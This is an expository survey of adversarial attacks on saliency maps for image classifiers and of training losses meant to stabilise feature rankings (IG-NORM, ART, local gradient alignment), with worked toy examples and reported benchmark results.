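# Gradient alignment and rank-correlation losses for stable saliency maps

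## Saliency maps, attacks on them, and measures of ranking stability

A saliency map scores each input feature of a neural network by how much it influenced a particular prediction. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heat map over the image. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which retina specialists who saw a model's predictions and saliency maps were more accurate than either unaided specialists or the model alone.

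Someone who uses a saliency map to see which part of an image mattered most cares mostly about the order of the scores. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that a change to the image too small to see can reshuffle that order while the network still predicts the same class. Researchers have since tried to reduce this fragility by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Some of these terms align the map with the image itself, some align it with maps at nearby inputs, and some preserve the ranking of the features more directly.

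### The input gradient and integrated gradients

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. Take the score $f_y(x)$ that the network assigns to class $y$, before the final step that turns scores into probabilities, and differentiate it with respect to every input feature:

$$g(x)=\nabla_x f_y(x).$$

A large entry in a saliency map means a small change in that pixel would change the class score a lot. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced this map for convolutional networks. Ghorbani and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry and divide it by the sum of all the absolute values, so multiplying the whole map by a constant does not count as a change.

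A model with two features shows the problem. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+x_2^2$, so the gradient is $(2x_1,\,2x_2)$. At the input $(1.0,\,1.1)$, the score is 2.21 and the map is $(2.0,\,2.2)$, with feature 2 ranked first. Moving each feature by 0.1, to $(1.1,\,1.0)$, leaves the score unchanged but changes the map to $(2.2,\,2.0)$, with feature 1 ranked first.

The input gradient has a separate weakness, which is that it only registers what happens right at the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the common activation function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the function is flat at $x=2$, so the gradient there gives the only feature a score of zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG),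 averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $b$, often a black image, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the ReLU example, IG assigns the feature the full change of 1. More generally, the IG scores of all features add up to $f_y(x)-f_y(b)$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over points on the line replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per map. Several proofs use different sets of axioms to single out the straight-line version, though *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

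For the two-feature model with baseline $(0,0)$, IG is $(x_1^2,\,x_2^2)$. The map is $(1.00,\,1.21)$ at the first input and $(1.21,\,1.00)$ at the second. Each map sums to 2.21, as completeness requires. The order of the features still flips between the two inputs, as it did for the plain gradient, so averaging along a path does not by itself make a ranking stable.

### The attribution attack

An attribution attack looks for such a flip on purpose. Write $I(x)$ for the normalized map, $D$ for some measure of how much two maps differ, and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change allowed to any single pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues pose the attack as a constrained optimization:

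$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{class}(x+\delta)=\mathrm{class}(x).$$

Their iterative feature importance attack solves it approximately. The top-k variant, which most later papers use for evaluation, runs as follows.

1. Compute the map of the clean image and record the set $B$ of its $k$ highest-scoring pixels.
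2. Define $D$ as minus the sum of the current scores of the pixels in $B$. Raising $D$ drains importance from the original top k.
3. Differentiate $D$ with respect to the image, and move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of that derivative.
4. Clip any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its starting value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of iterations, then return the image with the largest $D$ among those that kept the original class.

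On the two-feature model, with $k=1$ and $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.1$, one iteration is enough to change which feature ranks first. At $(1.0,\,1.1)$, feature 2 ranks first, with a normalized score of $x_2/(x_1+x_2)$. To lower that score, the attack raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, which moves the input to $(1.1,\,1.0)$, where feature 1 ranks first.

Two other variants change only $D$. The mass-center attack moves the map's center of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack increases the importance of a region chosen beforehand. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, reproduced an entire map of their choosing, for instance by perturbing a photograph of a dog until its map matched that of a cat. They manipulated the maps of 100 randomly selected images per attribution method without ever changing the predicted class.

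Ghorbani and colleagues tested their attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with 300 iterations each. As a control, they shifted every pixel up or down at random by 8 (on the usual scale of 0 to 255), which left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place. The attacks left even fewer. IG was the hardest of the three map types to attack.

They explain the fragility through the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by $H\delta$. A linear model has $H=0$ and a constant map, so an attack requires curvature. They add that the effect can grow with the number of input features, and illustrate this with the single-unit model $S=q(w^\top x)$. However, this example does not show that an attack can reorder features. Every entry of the model's gradient changes by the same factor, so the normalized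 map and the ranking stay the same under any perturbation that leaves the gradient nonzero. To reorder features, a network must combine at least two units that respond to different directions in the input.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient map is correct at both the original and the perturbed input, because the network's sensitivities differ between them. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that the usual robustness scores therefore confuse the fragility of the network with the faults of the attribution method, and proposes a metric for the method alone. This is less of a problem for a training loss, because training changes the network.

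### Four measures of similarity between maps

Suppose a clean image with four features has the map $a=(0.4,\,0.3,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ and the attacked image has $c=(0.3,\,0.2,\,0.4,\,0.1)$. Feature 3 moves from third place to first.

- **Top-k intersection** is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that stay in the top $k$. For $k=2$ the top sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which share one feature, so the value is 1/2.
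- **Kendall's rank correlation (τ)** goes through all pairs of features, subtracts the number that the two maps order oppositely from the number they order alike, and divides by the number of pairs:

$$\tau=\frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}(a_i-a_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(c_i-c_j).$$

Of the six pairs here, only (1, 3) and (2, 3) change order, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33.
- **Cosine similarity** is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, $a^\top c/(\|a\|\,\|c\|)$. The dot product is 0.27 and each squared length is 0.30, which gives 0.90.
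- **Pearson correlation** is the cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean, here 0.25 for both. The dot product falls to 0.02 and the squared lengths to 0.05, which gives 0.40.

The same pair of maps thus scores between 0.33 and 0.90, depending on the measure. Cosine similarity is high partly because saliency scores are usually non-negative, and two non-negative vectors are never more than 90 degrees apart. Adding 1 to every score in both maps would raise the cosine to 0.995 without changing the other three values. In the two-feature model, the gradient maps $(2.0,\,2.2)$ and $(2.2,\,2.0)$ have a cosine of 0.995 but a τ of −1, the lowest possible value.

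Most of the papers on training losses report top-k intersection and τ. Ghorbani and colleagues had used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the rank numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, switched to τ after finding that Spearman's correlation was often too high on two of their datasets, given how different the maps looked. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes τ differently, as the proportion of pairs in the same order, which would be 0.67 instead of 0.33 for the maps above. Both top-k intersection and τ depend only on the order of the scores, not their size, as Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*.

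That last property is why nobody can train on these measures directly. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. If the score of feature 2 in the attacked map $c$ rises from 0.20 to 0.29, no pair changes order, so τ stays at 0.33. Once the score passes 0.30, feature 2 overtakes feature 1 and τ drops to zero. Top-2 intersection does not change even then, because feature 2 replaces feature 1 as the one shared member. Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) state in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* that ranking is a piecewise constant operation, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. Training losses therefore use a differentiable surrogate in place of τ. The top-k attack also uses a surrogate, since step 2 lowers a sum of scores instead of the count of surviving pixels.

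### Min-max training and the IG-NORM objectives

The first defenses borrowed their structure from work on protecting predictions. In the scheme that Madry and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), training solves a min-max problem over the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x',y;\theta)\Big].$$

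For each training example, an inner search takes repeated gradient steps on the pixels to find the perturbed input $x'$ with the highest loss. The outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss at that point. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update is a descent direction when the loss is continuously differentiable. ReLU networks do not quite meet this condition, but in practice the worst-case loss falls consistently.

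Chen and colleagues carried the scheme over to attributions. They apply IG to the loss instead of the class score, and let the path run from the clean input $x$ to the perturbed input $x'$. Their first objective, IG-NORM, adds the size of that attribution to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{x'}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big].$$

The second, IG-SUM-NORM, puts the loss at the perturbed input inside the search as well:

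$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\Big\{\ell(x',y;\theta)+\beta\,\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big\}\Big].$$

These objectives differ from plain min-max training in their use of the 1-norm, the sum of absolute values. By completeness, the signed entries of $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')$ add up to $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. Chen and colleagues prove that replacing the norm in IG-NORM with this signed sum and setting $\lambda=1$ gives exactly the objective of Madry and colleagues. Large changes in attribution can cancel in a signed sum. In the two-feature model, with the score used in place of the loss, the path from $(1.0,\,1.1)$ to $(1.1,\,1.0)$ has the attribution $(0.21,\,-0.21)$, which has a sum of zero and a 1-norm of 0.42.

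Neither objective compares the two maps that a user would see, each computed from a black baseline. *FAR* (2020) shows that IG-NORM follows from a general penalty on the distance between two maps if the clean image is the baseline for both, because the clean image's own map is then zero everywhere. In the toy model, this distance equals the size of the change in the ordinary IG map, but the two quantities differ once features interact.

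Chen and colleagues then ran the top-k attack on IG maps from each kind of network. The table below gives top-k intersection and τ, with $k=1000$ for Flower and 100 for the other datasets.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.6%, 0.176 | 39.0%, 0.461 | 54.2%, 0.679 | 8.1%, 0.498 |
| Min-max on the loss | 62.6%, 0.242 | 46.1%, 0.625 | 68.9%, 0.752 | 55.9%, 0.778 |
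| IG-NORM | 71.4%, 0.284 | 59.2%, 0.617 | 74.8%, 0.756 | 64.7%, 0.759 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 72.5%, 0.311 | 72.1%, 0.675 | 74.0%, 0.768 | 66.3%, 0.797 |

Chen and colleagues describe their models as consistently better than plain min-max training on attribution robustness. That holds for top-k intersection, but IG-NORM has a slightly lower τ than min-max training on Fashion-MNIST and Flower. On Flower, min-max training without any attribution term already achieved most of the improvement over standard training. The Flower test set has only 136 images, so small differences on it mean little. Later papers still use both objectives as standard baselines.

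The optimization also had problems. When training on MNIST stopped, the ordinary loss was around 1, but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Training was unstable with deeper networks, and Chen and colleagues link this to the second derivatives in their objectives.

### Second derivatives and the softplus replacement

Training with a loss that contains a gradient requires second derivatives. Ordinary training uses one backward pass to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. If the loss itself contains $\nabla_x f_y(x)$, a first backward pass computes that gradient, and a second differentiates the result with respect to the weights. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, traces the procedure to Drucker and LeCun, who in 1992 trained with the loss $\ell+\lambda\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2^2$ to keep input gradients small. Penalties on attributions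 have since spread well beyond small image classifiers. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply them to internal features of language models with up to 32 billion parameters.

ReLU causes trouble here because it is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. For a single unit $f(x)=u\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with $wx$ positive, the input gradient is $uw$. Its derivative with respect to the weight $w$ is $u$, so training can still update the weight. But the input gradient does not depend on $x$, so its derivative there is zero and gives no search direction to an attacker or to the inner search of min-max training. The gradient map of a ReLU network changes with the input only in jumps, as units switch on or off. These jumps also appear in the training loss,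 though Etmann argues that averaging over a batch keeps them from doing much harm.

The usual fix is to swap ReLU for softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The second derivative of softplus is positive everywhere and peaks at $\beta/4$ where $z=0$. A large $\beta$ follows ReLU closely but concentrates the curvature in a narrow spike, while a small $\beta$ spreads it out. Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. compute their perturbations on a softplus version of the network and find that they still work on the original ReLU network. Singh et al. use softplus only for the part of their training loss that involves gradients and keep ReLU for the classification part.

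Softplus also stabilizes maps by itself. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that when an input moves along a surface of constant class score, its gradient map, scaled to unit length, changes by at most a constant times $\beta$ times the distance traveled. Computing maps with $\beta$ near 1 made them substantially harder to manipulate, without retraining. A paper that trains and evaluates with softplus therefore has to compare its results with those of a softplus network trained without its loss, because some of the improvement may come from the activation function.

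## Aligning the input gradient with the image

The IG-NORM objectives measure attribution along a path between two inputs. Attributional Robustness Training (ART), introduced by Singh and colleagues, instead treats an image as a vector of pixel values and trains the input gradient to point in the same direction. Some later papers call this method IGA. An attacker can change the image only slightly, so if the gradient stays closely aligned with the image at every nearby input, the gradient's direction can change only slightly too.

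### Alignment and distance from the decision boundary

ART grew out of a pattern in networks trained against adversarial attacks, the small perturbations that make a network predict the wrong class. In the saliency maps of these networks, structures from the image reappear, while the maps of ordinary networks barely relate to the image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained the pattern with a linear classifier that picks one of two classes by the sign of $w^\top x$. Its input gradient is $w$ everywhere. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, is

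$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos(x,w)|.$$

They define the alignment of any classifier by the same expression, with the gradient $g(x)$ in place of $w$: $a(x)=|x^\top g(x)|/\|g(x)\|$. For the linear classifier, alignment therefore equals the distance from the image to the boundary, so the gradient resembles the image more as that distance grows.

Neural networks depart from this in two ways. First, they have bias terms, constants that each layer adds to its output. Etmann and colleagues show that each class score of a ReLU network splits into $x^\top\nabla_x f$ and a remainder that comes from the biases. Second, the boundary depends on the gap between the top class score and its closest competitor, while a saliency map shows the gradient of one score. Let $h$ be the gradient of that gap and $c$ its bias remainder. If the network is roughly linear around $x$, the distance to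 the boundary is the gap divided by $\|h\|$, which gives

$$\rho(x)\approx\frac{x^\top h+c}{\|h\|}\;\le\;a(x)+\|x\|\,\left\|\frac{h}{\|h\|}-\frac{g(x)}{\|g(x)\|}\right\|+\frac{|c|}{\|h\|}.$$

If the last two terms are small, a network with a distant boundary must have high alignment. The converse does not follow, because a negative $c$ can cancel $x^\top h$ and leave the boundary right next to a well-aligned image. Singh and colleagues cite the result as if the dot product of image and gradient alone bounded the distance. The result also concerns the stability of the prediction, whereas ART depends on a link between alignment and the stability of the map.

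To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with double backpropagation at many penalty strengths and computed 1,000 adversarial examples for each. Median alignment rose with median robustness across both the ImageNet networks and the 16 MNIST networks, though it leveled off among the most robust MNIST networks. Within a single network, images with higher alignment were further from the decision boundary on MNIST, but the two had no visible correlation on ImageNet.

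Without the absolute value in the definition, the median alignment on ImageNet was about zero, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as with it. The size of the gradient's component along the image grew with robustness, whether that component was positive or negative, whereas ART rewards only a positive one.

Etmann and colleagues suggested training for alignment directly, with the penalty $\|x\|^2\|\nabla f\|^2-(x^\top\nabla f)^2$, but left the experiment to future work. They warned that the first term also shrinks the gradient, which by itself makes predictions more robust, so it would be hard to tell what caused any improvement. A cosine avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

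Other researchers doubted that the image is the right target. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, call the bound relatively loose and argue that a robust classifier's gradient should point toward the closest example of the nearest other class. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, made predictions more robust by aligning the gradient with other targets, such as the difference between a class's average image and the input.

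### The bound behind ART

Singh and colleagues justify their target with the triangle inequality. They rewrite the change in the gradient by subtracting and adding the image at both inputs:

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)=\big[g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\big]-\big[g(x)-x\big]+\delta.$$

The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. Both brackets measure the distance between a gradient and its own image, and both inputs lie in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, so neither bracket can exceed the largest such distance in the ball. Hence

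$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\;\le\;2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon.$$

Training that lowers the right side also lowers the ceiling on how far an attacker can move the gradient.

ART does not train on this Euclidean distance, however. It uses the cosine distance $d=1-\cos(g,x)$, which ignores how long the gradient and the image are. For vectors of unit length, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. Singh and colleagues give this identity in their appendix but do not carry it through the bound. With hats for vectors scaled to unit length and $d_{\max}$ for the largest cosine distance in the ball, the bound becomes

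$$\|\hat g(x+\delta)-\hat g(x)\|\;\le\;2\sqrt{2d_{\max}}+\|\widehat{x+\delta}-\hat x\|.$$

Suppose training keeps the cosine distance at or below 0.1 everywhere in the ball. The first term is then $2\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.89$. If we ignore the shift of the input, the squared distance between the two maps is at most 0.8, so their cosine distance is at most 0.4 and their cosine similarity is at least 0.6. In general, the guaranteed cosine similarity is $1-4d_{\max}$, which is zero when $d_{\max}=0.25$ and $-1$ when $d_{\max}=0.5$, so at that point the bound excludes nothing.

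The input shift weakens the guarantee a little more. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74. If the typical pixel value is 0.5, the image has a length of about 28, so its direction can shift by about 0.06. This lowers the guaranteed similarity from 0.6 to about 0.54. Even a similarity of 0.6 guarantees little about the ranking, since the earlier two-feature maps ranked their features in opposite orders at a cosine of 0.995.

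### Three checks on the argument

Singh and colleagues do not discuss the following objections, which rest on arithmetic and not on experiments.

A map can be stable without being aligned with the image. A linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$ has a constant map, which no attack can change. For $w=(0.1,\,0.9)$ and $x=(0.9,\,0.1)$, the dot product is 0.18 and both squared lengths are 0.82, so the cosine similarity between gradient and image is only 0.22. The Euclidean bound would allow the gradient to change by more than 2.2, even though it is constant. Adding 1 to the score increases the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary from 0.2 to 1.3, which makes the prediction more stable without changing the map or its alignment with the image.

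Alignment also does not guarantee a stable ranking. Halving the score of the earlier two-feature model gives $f(x)=(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$, whose gradient equals the input. Alignment is then perfect everywhere, and the first term of the bound is zero. Moving the input from $(1.0,\,1.1)$ to $(1.1,\,1.0)$ changes the input and the gradient by the same distance, 0.14, but still reverses the order of the two features.

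A perfectly aligned map ranks pixels by their values. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can reverse the order of two pixels only if their values differ by less than 16/255, about 6% of the full range. Much of a high-contrast image's ranking would survive such an attack, but almost any two pixels in a patch of clear sky could switch order.

The third problem is that perfect alignment around an image would make the classifier's score there depend only on the input's norm. If the gradient is a positive multiple of $x$ throughout a ball, moving at a right angle to $x$ does not change the score, so all inputs in the ball with the same norm get the same score. For ordinary pixel values, the norm is roughly the overall brightness. A network could behave this way around every training image and still assign different classes to different images. But close to any one image, changing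 the shapes it contains would not affect the score unless the norm changed too.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues analyze a task in which a classifier should depend on the input's norm. Points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1.0 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify the sphere. The most robust classifier compares the input's norm with 1.15. With the class scores they use, the gradient points outward for the outer class and inward for the inner class. The cosine similarity between the true class's gradient and the input is therefore −1 for the inner class, which is half the data. This would be the worst possible alignment under ART, even though the classifier is already as robust as possible.

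A classifier that responds to the content of an image can thus be only partly aligned with it, and at partial alignment the bound guarantees little. Etmann and colleagues point out that the degree of alignment also depends on how the pixels are encoded. For example, a gradient of $(0.9,\,0.1)$ is perfectly aligned with the image $(0.9,\,0.1)$. Subtracting 0.5 from each pixel changes the image to $(0.4,\,-0.4)$ and lowers the cosine similarity to 0.62, although a classifier adjusted for the shift would make the same predictions with the same gradient. Singh and colleagues normalize CIFAR-10 images by their mean and standard deviation, so darker-than-average pixels presumably have negative values in their target image.

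### The triplet loss and the training algorithm

The loss in ART is a triplet loss, a type of loss that pulls an anchor toward a positive example and away from a negative one. The anchor is the image, the positive example is the gradient of the true class score, $g^y$, and the negative example is the gradient of the highest-scoring wrong class, $g^{i^*}$:

$$L_{\text{attr}}(x,y)=\log\Big(1+\exp\big[d(g^{y}(x),x)-d(g^{i^*}(x),x)\big]\Big),\qquad i^*=\arg\max_{i\ne y}f_i(x).$$

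The margin is soft, so the loss falls smoothly as the true class's gradient gets closer to the image relative to the wrong class's gradient, and it never reaches zero. The loss ranges from 0.13 to 2.13 and equals 0.69 when the two gradients are equally close to the image.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two cosine distances, while the bound involves only the true class. The loss is 0.37 when the cosine similarities are 0.8 for the true class and 0 for the wrong one. It is also 0.37 when they are 0.3 and −0.5, although the true class's gradient is then much less aligned with the image. The network can therefore lower the loss without lowering the bound, by turning the wrong class's gradient away from the image.

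The linear model has the opposite mismatch, because its map is already stable but its loss is not zero. If the two class scores are $w^\top x$ and $-w^\top x$, with the same values as before, the loss is 0.50. Training would lower it by turning $w$ toward the image.

The full objective adds this term to the ordinary classification loss and evaluates both at a perturbed input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{attr}}(x+\delta,y)\big],\qquad \delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{attr}}(x+\delta,y).$$

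For each batch of images, the algorithm runs as follows, with the settings that Singh and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

1. Add uniform random noise of up to $\varepsilon=8/255$ to every pixel.
2. Differentiate $L_{\text{attr}}$ with respect to the image and move every pixel by 1.5/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Clip any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value.
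3. Repeat step 2 until it has run three times.
4. At the resulting input, find the highest-scoring wrong class and compute both gradients on a softplus version of the network with $\beta=50$.
5. Add the classification loss, computed with ReLU, to $\lambda=0.5$ times $L_{\text{attr}}$, and update the weights.

Steps 1 to 3 are an inner maximization, so ART is a min-max method. It searches for the nearby input with the worst alignment, whereas ordinary min-max training searches for the one with the highest classification loss. ART never compares the map of the clean image with the map of the perturbed one.

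ART's search takes only three steps of 1.5/255, for a total of 4.5/255, so it could not reach the edge of the allowed range without the random start. The min-max baseline on CIFAR-10 takes ten steps of 2/255, but each ART step requires more computation because it uses second derivatives.

Singh and colleagues varied the settings one at a time. More than three search steps brought no further improvement. Stability rose with $\lambda$ and leveled off after 0.75, while clean accuracy began to fall. Stability rose with $\beta$ at first, then fell at higher values, presumably because there was too little curvature to guide the search.

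Because the classification loss also uses the perturbed input, ART trains the network to classify perturbed images correctly. This may account for part of its advantage over standard training, so the comparison with ordinary min-max training is more informative.

### How stable the maps were

Singh and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network. They attacked the IG maps of 1,000 random test images with the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, using 50 steps, $k=100$ and a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel. According to their appendix, the attack measured dissimilarity with Kendall's correlation, τ. Since τ provides no derivative to follow, the attack presumably used it only to pick the most damaging input it had visited.

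They repeated the comparison on SVHN (digits from house numbers), GTSRB (traffic signs) and Flower. The table gives top-k intersection and τ.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.25%, 0.4917 | 60.43%, 0.5650 | 68.74%, 0.7648 | 38.22%, 0.5643 |
| Min-max on the loss | 69.00%, 0.7227 | 39.67%, 0.5556 | 86.13%, 0.8842 | 80.84%, 0.8414 |
| ART | 92.90%, 0.9176 | 61.37%, 0.7260 | 91.96%, 0.8934 | 79.84%, 0.8487 |

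ART has a large lead on CIFAR-10, where an attack displaced about 7 of the top 100 pixels after ART and 31 after min-max training. ART's clean accuracy there was between those of the other two methods. On SVHN, ART kept less than one percentage point more of the top 100 than standard training did, though its τ was much higher. Min-max training made the top 100 less stable on SVHN than standard training did, so comparing ART only with min-max training would overstate its benefit. On GTSRB, ART leads min-max training in τ by only 0.009. On Flower, ART is one point behind min-max training in top-k intersection and slightly ahead in τ, which is effectively a tie on such a small test set.

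ART also scored higher than IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM on GTSRB and Flower, but the comparison is unfair because Singh and colleagues copied the scores of both objectives from Chen and colleagues instead of retraining. On Flower, standard training scored 38.22% in the experiments of Singh and colleagues but 8.1% in those of Chen and colleagues. Much of ART's apparent lead over the two IG objectives could therefore come from a different network or training setup.

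The bound concerns the plain gradient, but on CIFAR-10 the gradient map was less stable than the IG map under every kind of training.

| Training | Gradient | GradSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.72%, 0.0950 | 4.50%, 0.1652 |
| Min-max on the loss | 54.80%, 0.5406 | 45.05%, 0.5980 |
| ART | 76.07%, 0.7031 | 48.31%, 0.6235 |

One likely reason is that IG multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, which a small perturbation can barely change. Most of ART's lead over min-max training disappears with GradSHAP, a relative of IG that averages over several baselines.

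Singh and colleagues also tried the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, which pushes the IG map toward that of another image. Under this attack, ART kept 70.64% of the top pixels with a τ of 0.6476, compared with 31.81% and 0.3629 for min-max training. However, Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, later measured a lower top-k intersection for ART than for standard training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

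In a separate experiment on bird photographs, Singh and colleagues drew a box around the highlighted region of each map and counted how often it overlapped sufficiently with the bird's true bounding box. For gradient maps from a ResNet-50, the type of map that ART trains, the rate rose from 50.2% with standard training to 82.65% with ART. For class activation maps, which come from the network's last convolutional layer instead of the input gradient, it fell slightly, from 60.37% to 58.87%.

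### Which part of the loss does the work

Singh and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with five alternatives to choose their loss. In the table, adversarial accuracy means accuracy on images perturbed to cause a wrong prediction.

| Loss | Top-k | τ | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between clean and perturbed gradients | 74.78% | 0.7140 | 91.34% | 15.15% |
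| Euclidean distance between gradient and image | 68.41% | 0.6975 | 91.66% | 16.64% |
| Cosine distance between gradient and image | 91.25% | 0.8928 | 89.21% | 35.95% |
| Triplet loss, lowest-scoring class as negative | 90.75% | 0.8332 | 89.94% | 37.93% |
| Triplet loss, highest-scoring wrong class as negative (ART) | 92.90% | 0.9176 | 89.84% | 37.50% |

The first two rows test the bound most directly. The first loss is the quantity the bound is meant to control, and the second is the bound itself in its original Euclidean form. Training on the bound produced less stable maps than training on the quantity, and slightly less stable maps than ordinary min-max training, so the derivation does not explain why ART works.

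Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance raised top-k intersection by almost 23 points and more than doubled adversarial accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy by about 2.5 points. Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mismatch in scale between gradients and images. Euclidean distance penalizes differences in length, even though a gradient's length does not affect the ranking.

The triplet form contributes much less. Using the highest-scoring wrong class as the negative example raised top-k intersection by 1.65 points and τ by 0.025 over the plain cosine loss. Using the lowest-scoring class made both measures worse than with the plain cosine loss, so the benefit depends on which class is the negative example.

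In another variant, the inner search targeted inputs that raised both the classification loss and $L_{\text{attr}}$. Adversarial accuracy rose to 52.31%, above the 44.07% of ordinary min-max training. But top-k intersection fell from 92.90% to 74.24% and τ from 0.9176 to 0.7786, so most of ART's lead in stability depends on searching only for poor alignment.

The ablation does not include a loss that measures the cosine between the gradients at the clean and perturbed inputs. Its only loss that compares gradients at two inputs uses a distance that depends on the gradients' lengths, and every loss that uses a cosine compares the gradient with the image. The large jump between the second and third rows could therefore come from the cosine alone, and the missing loss would be needed to separate its effect from that of using the image as a reference.

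## Aligning gradients at nearby inputs

ART's ablation did not include a loss that compares the directions of the gradients at a clean and a perturbed input. Joo, Jeong and colleagues trained networks with such a loss in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2022). They started from a weakness in earlier penalties, which a network can lower by shrinking its gradients without changing their direction. Their loss replaces the inner search of min-max training with a single random perturbation, and it does not use the image as a reference.

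### Shrinking gradients without turning them

Suppose the gradient is $(2,1)$ at an image and $(1,2)$ at a slightly perturbed copy, so the two maps rank the features in opposite orders. The Euclidean distance between the gradients is 1.41 and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Multiplying both gradients by 0.1 gives $(0.2,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,0.2)$, which reduces the distance to 0.14, but the cosine is still 0.8 and the order of the features still flips. Both maps would look the same as before the scaling, because software rescales a map to a fixed range before displaying it.

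A network can easily shrink its gradients without changing its predictions. If training multiplies the last layer's weights and biases by 0.1, every class score and its gradient shrink to a tenth, but the same class still has the highest score.

The classification loss limits this shrinkage because it falls as the gaps between class scores grow. With two classes and a gap of 5, the loss is 0.007. Scaling the scores by 0.1 reduces the gap to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.47. But a network could still have short gradients at the training images while keeping its scores far apart, if the scores change steeply only in the space between classes.

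Joo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two-layer networks trained on synthetic two-class data. Replacing ReLU with softplus brought the gradients at two neighboring points closer in both distance and direction. They then added a regularizer that rewards uncertain predictions. The distance shrank, but the cosine similarity was very low, because the gradients had mostly become shorter. This regularizer favors small score gaps by design, so we can't infer from this example how often a penalty on gradient distance fails in the same way.

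### Penalties on the Hessian

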